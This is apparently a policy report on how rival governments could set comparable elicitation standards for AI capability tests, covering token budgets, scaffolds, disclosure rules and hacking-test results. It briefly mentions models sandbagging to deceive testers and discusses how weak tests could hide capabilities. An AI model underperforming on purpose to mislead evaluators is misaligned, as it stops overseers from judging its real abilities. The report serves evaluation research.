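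This position lies between the identical-inputs and best-effort rules. Two governments could agree on the tasks and the marking scheme and leave each other free to choose the elicitation. This would avoid arguments over a shared scaffold that favours one side's model, but they would still need some other protection against a lazy or deliberately weak effort.

The Network says testers should keep a record so that others can judge whether the test was fair. Every time testers change the procedure, they should write down what they changed, why, and how the result changed. They should also list the settings they tried and discarded, and explain why they chose the final ones. The record includes the full inputs and outputs of each run, the model version, the company or service that ran the model, and whether its safeguards were active.

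The list of discarded settings would be especially informative to a rival because it would show whether a team tried 40 scaffolds or two before choosing the best one. But the record doesn't set a minimum number of attempts, so a team could stop after two and still document its work perfectly. A government could also invent entries or leave out the scaffold that worked best, so the other side would need some way to verify the logs.

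The Network's document does not cover agentic tests. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but for advice on scaffolds and on the isolated computers in which agents work, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft and the example protocol that METR published with its guidelines. The omission matters because hacking tests usually involve agents, and because testers have the most freedom to vary their effort when they test agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that, after meeting in Seoul in July, the Network's members will give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

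### Tying the amount of effort to a purpose

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, network members had already agreed at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego on the general principle that testers should decide what an evaluation is for and adjust the elicitation to that purpose. Some tests should measure the best performance a model can reach, and others its performance in ordinary use. The members left open which elicitation measures testers should prioritize when they are short of money, people or time.

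The French institute has since suggested an answer, which UK AISI summarises. Under this approach, testers would first identify the decision the result will inform and what result would change it, then start with light testing and test more thoroughly if that produces a signal. This is sensible for an institute with a small budget and an honest interest in the answer, but between rivals it would often miss the model that matters. In the earlier example, A's model solves only 5% of the tasks at the smallest budget, so a light first test might give no reason to run a larger one.

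The European Union's code is stricter. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must use techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The code lists inference compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things they can adjust.

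The duties mentioned earlier, to match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, partly define the phrase. To match expected use, a company must test with an equivalent scaffold and tools. This covers the uses the company itself plans, as well as software that others already use with similar models, if the company knows about it and cannot rule out similar use of its own model. If a security firm releases a much better hacking scaffold, a company that knows customers are using it with comparable models can no longer test with a worse one.

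This raises the required effort as techniques improve, without any change to the text. The code's glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, so a company cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors do the same. Within one legal system, a regulator can use this standard because it may question companies and compare them. Two rival governments have no shared regulator, so each could claim that its own methods were the state of the art, and neither could refute the other without revealing its better methods.

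The code goes into more detail about resources than about methods. Testing teams need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They also need enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can find and fix the software faults and refusals that would artificially lower a score. Someone with a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field would normally have the expertise the code requires.

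The code gives only one duration for testing, 20 business days, which it describes as appropriate for most risks and methods. That period includes adapting the tests, fixing faults, running the tests and analysing the results, so only part of it goes to elicitation. The figure is also just an example, and a company can argue that its own test needs less time. Another drawback for rivals is that a team of 50 can do far more in 20 days than a team of three. The code calls for adequate staffing to address this, but doesn't specify a number.

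Scores also become outdated, so under the code a company should update its report if its model gains new tools or more inference compute, or if testing methods improve materially. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. Rival governments could combine events and deadlines in the same way to decide when a declared score has expired.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, which are meant to avoid underestimating what a model can do, now also appears in a framework text that METR (2025) published with notes on which parts come from the code.

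### How much a reader learns about the effort

A government that cannot dictate how much effort its rival puts into testing could at least ask for a description of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard is mainly for companies that publish test results with a new model, but McCaslin and colleagues think others could easily extend it to fields such as cybersecurity.

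Three of its criteria concern elicitation. The report must identify the exact version of the model, state which safeguards were active and how the testers adapted to them, and describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. The standard has a minimum level and a higher level for full credit. To meet the minimum for the model version, the company must state which versions it tested, whether one of them was the released version, and whether they had all their safeguards. If it tested only an earlier version, it gets full credit by estimating how much the released model's capability differs.

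McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under other testing conditions. Those results could be the most useful to a rival. If the rival can see that removing a tool lowered the score by 20 points, or that doubling the number of attempts raised it by 3, it can begin to estimate the elicitation gap.

However, the standard grades only the reporting. A company could test its model with one poor prompt, describe the prompt exactly and fully meet the elicitation criteria. A reader with enough expertise would notice the weak effort, but the standard doesn't require the company to try harder.

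The European code has companies send much of this information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They must explain how they elicited the model and what resources the testers had. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Random samples are an easy check for careless testing. If two of five show the agent failing because its software crashed, the score is probably too low. But five samples would miss a fault that affects 5% of attempts about 77% of the time.

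Full disclosure would be harder between rivals, who would be teaching each other their techniques. Network members recognise a similar risk, that openness could help someone reproduce a harmful capability. The Canadian institute, as UK AISI describes its contribution, favours stating a test's purpose and method clearly while withholding dangerous data and ways around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, which then provides a statement for the public report. The United States and China would first have to find one that both would trust with such information. Even the European code lets a company redact its report when national security laws that apply to it require this.

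In practice, companies' reports have differed widely. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight of them disclosed about a recent model with the code's elicitation requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. The institute found no mention of elicitation from two American companies, Meta and xAI, or from all three Chinese companies in the comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These five may have done elicitation without reporting it publicly, and all eight models are now at least a year old.

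The three companies that did report also used different amounts of effort. Anthropic gave its model five attempts at some virology questions, OpenAI allowed 12 at hacking exercises, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its hacking tests. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 23% with five attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. A reader who saw only those final scores would wrongly infer a large difference in ability.

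Google DeepMind also reported two ways of dividing about 32 hours of testing on machine-learning tasks: 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. A rule that fixed only the total time would allow either, though long tasks favour the longer runs. OpenAI's report listed helpful-only training, scaffolding and prompting among its techniques but did not specify which evaluations used them, so readers could not match any score to the effort behind it.

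### The requirements side by side

The table compares what each text asks for. The column for the Network also reflects much of NIST's draft, on which its members built.

| | METR | AI Security Institute | Network | European Commission | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Best available, with stated minimum features | Guidance on building one | Outside its scope | Match likely misusers and expected use | Describe it |
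| Tools | Command line at least | Check that the model uses them well | Outside its scope | Match likely misusers and expected use | Describe them |
| Fine-tuning | Basic training for instructions, tools and agency | None specified in the published summary | None specified | One of several suggested techniques | Describe it |
| Compute | At least twice the cost of human labour, in the accompanying protocol | No amount in the published summary | Report reasoning effort and number of attempts | Adequate for long, parallel and repeated runs | State the number of runs |
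| Stopping point | All major causes of failure, or the top five if new ones keep appearing | Exhaust useful prompting techniques | A level relevant to the purpose | State of the art; 20 business days as an example | None |
| Disclosure | Explanation of failures and two declarations | Successes and failures, shared among staff | Every change, with its reason and effect | Methods, resources and at least five random samples per evaluation | Model version, safeguards and techniques |

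Only METR sets a numerical floor on compute. If a specialist who earns $100 an hour would need 10 hours for a task, the labour costs $1,000, and the tester must allow the model at least twice that, $2,000, in computation. At $5 per million tokens, that buys 400 million tokens. The floor usefully rises with the difficulty of the task, but it also depends on wages and token prices, which differ between countries. If specialists in B earn $50 an hour and tokens cost the same there, B's testers need allow only 200 million tokens for the same task. Two governments would have to agree on a common wage and token price, or convert the floor into tokens once and both use that number.

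None of the government texts in the table sets a minimum number of tokens, attempts or dollars. The texts contain few direct arguments against a minimum, but they give several reasons for leaving the amount open.

Tests have different purposes, which is a good reason not to set one minimum level of testing effort for all evaluations. The Network defines elicitation as bringing out an ability to the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which need not be the highest level possible. The same minimum would be wasteful for a test of how a model performs in a customer-service application and too low for a test of what a spy agency could do with it. That reason is much weaker for two governments that have already chosen the tasks and know why they want the score.

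Cost is another issue. The Network wrote for independent evaluators who may have little money, and it leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. Under the European code, scrutiny of a model should be proportionate to its risk, with simpler procedures for smaller companies. The United States and China could afford a high minimum level of testing effort for the few models they would declare, although a minimum near the limit of one side's computing capacity would still cause disputes.

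Evaluators also expect their methods to change. The European code calls for interpretation according to its purpose because AI develops so quickly. A budget of 50 million tokens might be generous this year and meagre next year. Negotiators could give the number an expiry date, much as the code requires new reports every six months. A harder problem is that techniques transfer poorly between models, so the same number of tokens can allow a thorough test of one model and only a superficial test of another.

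Finally, a floor on testing effort needs supporting evidence. When METR wrote its guidelines, it relied mostly on its own experience of testing models. Researchers have since measured how scores change over a wide range of token budgets, and the UK institute is trying to use such measurements to set a minimum informative budget for testers.

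## Controlled experiments on inference compute

A minimum budget is only worth negotiating if it changes the score. Until late 2025, a larger budget often made little difference. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so with extra tokens they mostly took more failed steps. The effects were much larger in 2026 experiments, especially in hacking tests.

### Hacking tests with 50 million tokens

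AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each organisation tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn means issuing one command and reading the result. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run, because the full record would not have fitted in the model's memory.

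Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as capability tests typically allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as failures.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about as many points as the last, as in the notification example above. AISI uses the rise in that example, from 5% to 30%, to illustrate how a model could cross a danger threshold. Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. To repeat its gain between 10 million and 50 million tokens, a model would need another 200 million.

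A run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. AISI cautions that both organisations made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold.

### Seven benchmarks and three ways to spend more

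McFadyen and colleagues extended the method beyond hacking. Their main experiment covered three generations of models each from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). These models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and both companies have since replaced them. The researchers ran them on five public benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They also used AISI's existing results for two hacking tests: a set of 71 separate exercises, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With those results, the study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks.

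In the main experiment every model had the same simple scaffold, with three additions:

- Larger token budgets, from 5 million to 30 million per attempt. The hacking tests allowed 50 million and 100 million.
- Context compaction. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part.
- Repeated submissions, up to 999 in one attempt. In half the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was right, or how many points it had earned. A separate model ended the attempt if the answers had become repetitive.

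The table gives the average gains, in points, on the five public benchmarks. The gain from more tokens is the difference between the scores at the tested budget and at the largest budget in common use. The gain from further answers is the difference between the scores for the model's first answer and its best. The last column shows the result when the researchers split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

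| Benchmark | Largest usual budget | Tested budget | More tokens | Further answers | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
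| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

These averages are rough. On FrontierMath, where the researchers had only 12 tasks, the spread between models was almost as large as the average gain.

A flat curve of score against token budget can be misleading. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget about 600 times larger added almost nothing. Yet letting the models answer again added 14 points, and ten separate attempts added 28. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the curve was flat because the models lacked medical knowledge, the grading model stopped detecting improvements, or the scaffold was a poor fit for the task. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

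McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if the last doubling of the token budget adds less than 0.3 points, which is a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase. By that measure, all ten models on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The curves were flat for the oldest model, which had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, which had already completed most of the attack. A rival therefore could not tell from a flat curve alone whether a model was weak or very strong.

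The size of the reported gain also depends on what counts as a usual token budget. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that its limits correspond to anything from 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. Extra tokens beyond the top of that range raised scores only slightly. AISI says scores on the same benchmark keep rising even at ten times the typical budget, which is true if the typical budget is near the bottom of the range.

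Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Further answers added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each one was right, and 9 points when they didn't. In both cases they gave credit if any answer was correct, even if the model couldn't identify which one. Feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but less so for expert advice, which the person asking often can't check.

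Published test results often leave out these details. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported scores on the seven benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 46% no limit on the number of answers.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues traced the progress between generations mainly to newer models' greater reach and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two of five attempts, and reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks. Newer models also used fewer tokens to solve a task on some benchmarks, but this was less consistent.

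More capable models gain more from extra tokens because they can solve harder tasks, which tend to take longer. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. The trend implies billions for a week-long task. A small token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers the score of a newer model that could have solved them more than that of an older model, which would fail most of them anyway. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

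Estimated time horizons rise with the number of tokens a model can use. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a given success rate, here 80%. For the most capable models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

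The 14-hour figure should be treated with some caution because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens, so the estimate at 50 million tokens extrapolates beyond the tasks AISI had.

AISI keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running series so that it can compare results over time, and accepts that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, it says, success rates become too high for it to calculate time horizons.

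The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.8 months at the smaller budget, it would double every 3 months at the larger one. These trends are averages over many tasks, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

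### What a common cap does to the gap between two sides

Suppose that government A has a model like the most capable ones in AISI's analysis, and that B has the other recent model.

| Common cap | A's time horizon | B's time horizon | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 3 |
| 50 million tokens | 14 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours | 3.5 |

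The higher cap makes the difference in hours more than seven times as large but hardly changes the ratio. Many agreements would depend on the hours. For example, if an agreement required special precautions for models with a time horizon of eight hours or more, neither side would have to take them under the low cap, and only A would under the high cap.

The ratio can also widen when one side is further behind. Suppose B's models match the ones A had a year earlier, and time horizons double at the two rates in the example above. A year contains 2.5 doublings at the slower rate and 4 at the faster one, so A would seem about 6 times ahead under the low cap and 16 times ahead under the high cap.

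A low common cap thus hides some of the gap between the two sides that a high cap would show. A leading side that wants to avoid restrictions and a weaker side that wants to hide how far behind it is both have a reason to argue for a low cap. They could easily agree on a budget that leaves both with little information. The weaker side would lose more from that agreement if it were mainly worried about what the leading side's intelligence services could do with 50 million tokens.

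A high cap shows the gap only if the tasks are hard enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt without the cap. An uncapped test on those six tasks would show no difference between GPT-5.5 and a much stronger model. Negotiators would have to choose the cap and the tasks together, and replace the tasks as models improved.

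### Software tasks that gained little

The pattern may not hold everywhere, and AISI itself cites evidence from METR about software tasks. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, allowing 8 million tokens per task. The curve had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary result barely changed.

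Opus 4.5 was also one of the ten models still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million tokens. The two tests used different scaffolds and measures, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that the right budget depends on the type of task as well as the model. An agreement covering both hacking and programming would probably need a separate budget for each.

Other software tests show gains at much higher budgets. AISI cites MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Solutions kept improving over the whole range, but the gains shrank, and long runs eventually lost their advantage over repeated independent attempts.

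Staff at METR have also seen apparent limits disappear. In the blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr recalls that he and his colleagues expected progress to level off on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. A single run usually did level off, but the score kept rising when they took the best result from more and more runs. He adds that METR does not yet know at what point more tokens stop helping.

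### Deciding when a budget is large enough

AISI proposes a minimum informative budget, the point at which reach stops growing. This would suit a notification agreement, since a rival mostly wants to know which attacks have become possible and would care less whether the success rate on an easy one has risen from 80% to 85%. The budget would also vary by model, so testers could stop early with a weak one.

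However, testers can confirm that reach has stopped growing at 50 million tokens only by paying for runs well beyond 50 million. The curve may also never flatten, in which case there is no plateau score. METR (2026) raises this objection to plateau scores in general, in a review of ways to measure what agents can do. None of the ten models on the hacking exercises had levelled off at 50 million tokens, and AISI says the latest models score higher still with more than 100 million.

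Reach can also stop growing because the model has solved every task in the test. A government that wanted to use little compute on testing could propose easy tasks, let its model solve all of them with 5 million tokens, and call that budget informative.

Testers can also miss tasks that a model solves only rarely. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten, on average, has only about an 8% chance of passing that test. An attacker who can try 50 times would almost certainly succeed. Testers could count a single success instead, but they would then need more attempts to find out whether the number of tasks within reach had stopped growing.

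Cost per success is a better measure when successes are rare. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, or equivalently, the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. On one of Irregular's tasks, involving a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. On a harder task, involving moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should regard such tasks as practically solved, because many attackers could afford to keep trying.

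As noted earlier, the budget that minimizes the cost per success is too small for a rival's purposes. On Irregular's network task, successful runs cost only $7.15 on average because they ended as soon as the model reached its goal, while failed runs continued to the limit and accounted for most of the spending. A tester trying to minimize the cost per success would cut runs short and lose the slow successes, which may be solutions to the hardest problems.

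Negotiators could also count a task as solved if the cost per success is below an agreed sum, such as $10,000. A declared score would then be easier to interpret because it would show what an attacker with that much money could expect to achieve.

The cost per success is undefined when a model never succeeds, which can easily happen by chance. At a success rate of 1.7%, ten attempts have an 84% chance of all failing. Irregular therefore wants testers to state how much they spent before giving up, since a failure after $10,000 means far more than one after $2. Because prices change, Irregular would also have testers report tokens alongside dollars.

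Irregular also limits the idea to attackers who can retry freely. A state that attacks a well-defended target may get only one chance, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The success rate then matters more than the price.

### Tokens, operations, money or time

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, but the same token budget does not necessarily give two models the same opportunity, because some models write much more than others. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested agents on tasks from scientific software. OpenAI's Astra solved 63.1% of the tasks and wrote an average of 13,900 tokens per task. Anthropic's Fable solved 67.1% and wrote 85,700, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 36.0% and wrote 172,400. A cap of 50,000 written tokens would probably have affected Astra very little and ended many of Fable's attempts early.

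The token count also depends on whether it includes what the model reads. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of notes at each of 100 steps reads 10 million tokens, even if it writes only 50,000. A scaffold that keeps shorter notes would read far fewer. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, but some published limits cover only what it writes.

Even tokens of the same kind can take different amounts of computation. A larger model generally does more arithmetic per token. The computation per token can also grow as the text in memory gets longer, because many models compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found signs that this growth is much smaller in Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models than in OpenAI's GPT models.

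Governments could count arithmetic operations instead. If A's model performs ten times as many operations per token as B's, a budget of 50 million tokens for A would correspond to 500 million for B. This is the most direct measure of computing effort. But A would have to reveal enough about its model's design for B to check the conversion, and developers usually keep such details secret.

Measuring testing effort in money captures kinds of effort that a token count misses. METR (2026) recommends this measure for tests of AI research, after trials in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents ran many experiments on powerful chips, and these experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which a token cap would not have limited. Money works less well as a measure between rival states, because prices differ and a government can influence them.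 For example, a state that owns both the model and the data centre could charge its testers almost any price.

Time is easy to measure and matters in a real attack, but it depends on how fast the tester's computers produce tokens, so a government that wanted a low score could run its model on slow or overloaded machines. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, corrected for this by recalculating its results as if every model produced 100 tokens per second. At that speed, Astra finished faster than Anthropic's Opus because it wrote fewer tokens.

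A time limit can also affect which model appears stronger. In *ScienceIDE*, Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes and Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook it after about 31 minutes. These figures come from one-hour runs that the researchers divided up afterwards. METR points out that an agent that knows it has ten minutes may work differently from one that expects an hour. METR thinks testers should ideally tell agents their budget, though nobody knows how much difference this makes.

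Agents may not use the time they have, either. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to several days. Astra kept to the requested times, but Fable did not. Even an agent that runs for the full period may have stopped making progress. The post by joelbkr mentions a test in which several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although they were allowed ten. A generous time limit does little unless testers also make the agent continue, for example by asking it to try again after each answer.

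Governments could set the cap in tokens, counting everything a model reads and writes, and make it high enough for the model that uses more tokens to finish the test. If each side also reported its computing operations, spending and time, the other could see whether equal caps had produced very unequal tests.

### What a thorough test would cost

Suppose a government tests its model on 78 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and pays AISI's average of $10 per attempt. The total is

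78 × 10 × $10 = $7,800.

This pays for one configuration (a scaffold with one set of prompts and tools). Trying twenty configurations would cost $156,000, or $936,000 if every attempt cost $60, the most that AISI paid. The salaries of skilled testers would add to these sums, but the United States or China could easily afford any of them.

Testers could also spend less without lowering the token budget. They could try all twenty configurations on a tuning set of the same size, with two attempts per task, for $31,200. They would then run only the best configuration on the evaluation set, with ten attempts per task, for another $7,800. The total would be $39,000, a quarter of the full price.

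The choice of tasks matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that distributing tests better could cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 83%. With the same number of tasks, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the expected reliability of a ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But this method is for ranking agents, and a government looking for the most dangerous thing a model can do may still need many attempts at a few very hard tasks.

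Those tasks would be much more expensive. If $60 buys 50 million tokens, a billion-token run like the longest ones on MirrorCode costs $1,200. Attempting 78 such tasks ten times each would then cost $936,000 for one configuration and about $18.7 million for twenty. Twenty configurations could use 15.6 trillion tokens, which might be difficult for a side that is short of chips.

AISI is trying to reduce this cost by forecasting results at large budgets from cheaper runs. If A used such a forecast in a declaration, B would have to decide whether to trust the forecasting method as well as the test.

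## Comparisons of scaffolds and tool access

Two testers can allow the same number of tokens and still get very different scores, because the scaffold determines what a model can remember and do. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two scaffolds. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports a best score of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

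### One model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and scores higher by using fewer actions. Remembering earlier turns therefore helps, and the two scaffolds differ mainly in how they handle memory.

The Standard harness is the same minimal software for every company's models. A model can write notes there and carry them forward, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. With Astra, this harness kept the private reasoning between moves and condensed long records.

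The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the harnesses at each setting, with the cost of each run in brackets.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
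| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting changed the score by only about 3 points, and every run cost less than its Standard counterpart. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may explain differences of a point or two, but almost certainly not gaps of 36 points or more.

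OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory mattered so much for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

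ARC Prize still treats the Standard harness as the "apples-to-apples" comparison. Every model gets the same interface and all the information it needs to solve each game, and must decide what to write down. A score difference between two companies' models therefore can't come from one company's better memory software. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results.

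An identical interface may still handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness may lower their scores more than those of a model trained to rely on written notes.

Comparing scores from different scaffolds can mislead. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Two governments that each declared one score without naming the scaffold could easily make the same mistake.

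A scaffold can also supply too much of the solution. The Decoder reports a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score reflected the engineers' knowledge of the game. The Provider Adapter's memory features are general, so this objection applies to it much less. The risk of building task knowledge into a scaffold is another reason to hide the evaluation set from the people who build it.

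### Earlier gains from better software

Better software had already produced large gains in hacking tests. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that Meta published in 2024, showed success rates of 5% on one type of memory flaw and 24% on a harder type. Glazunov and Brand of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, added tools and let the model reason in steps. The rates rose to 100% and 76%, as Petrov and Volkov (2025) recount in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The first rate rose twentyfold, but a ratio that large is possible only when the original score is 5% or lower.

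Petrov and Volkov also describe a benchmark of hacking exercises on which the reported success rate with GPT-4o was at most 40%. They and two colleagues reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of elicitation.

The estimate cited earlier, of a gain worth five to twenty times the training compute, dates from 2023. Expressing gains in training compute lets readers compare improvements on different tests, which percentages do not allow. But the estimate is too old to use as a safety margin for current models, because developers now produce some of these gains themselves when they train models to act as agents.

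### Studies with many models and scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) offers broader evidence than a single case of how much scaffolds matter. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. On a test of using websites, Anthropic's models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. A negotiator who chose either as the shared scaffold would have unintentionally favoured one company.

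Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on fixing software, though the general one was usually cheaper. If an agreement used a single scaffold for all its tests, the scores would probably understate what the models could do on many of them.

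These models are now old, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses a larger version of the same data, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models (counting one model at two reasoning settings as two). It estimates how well a ranking would hold up under other tasks and scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across the nine benchmarks, the values range from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves.

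More tasks would not do much to close this gap. In simplified notation, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

R = M ÷ (M + T/t + F/s + E/(t × s)).

M is the variation in the models' general ability, T is the variation in which tasks are hard for which models, F is the variation in how well particular models work with particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. In a test with t tasks and s scaffolds, the terms with T and E shrink towards zero as t grows, but F/s does not. If F is as large as M, reliability with one scaffold cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks the testers use. Three scaffolds raise that limit to 0.75. In the real data, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

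These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On the website test, the estimated agreement between scaffolds was 0.151, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577.

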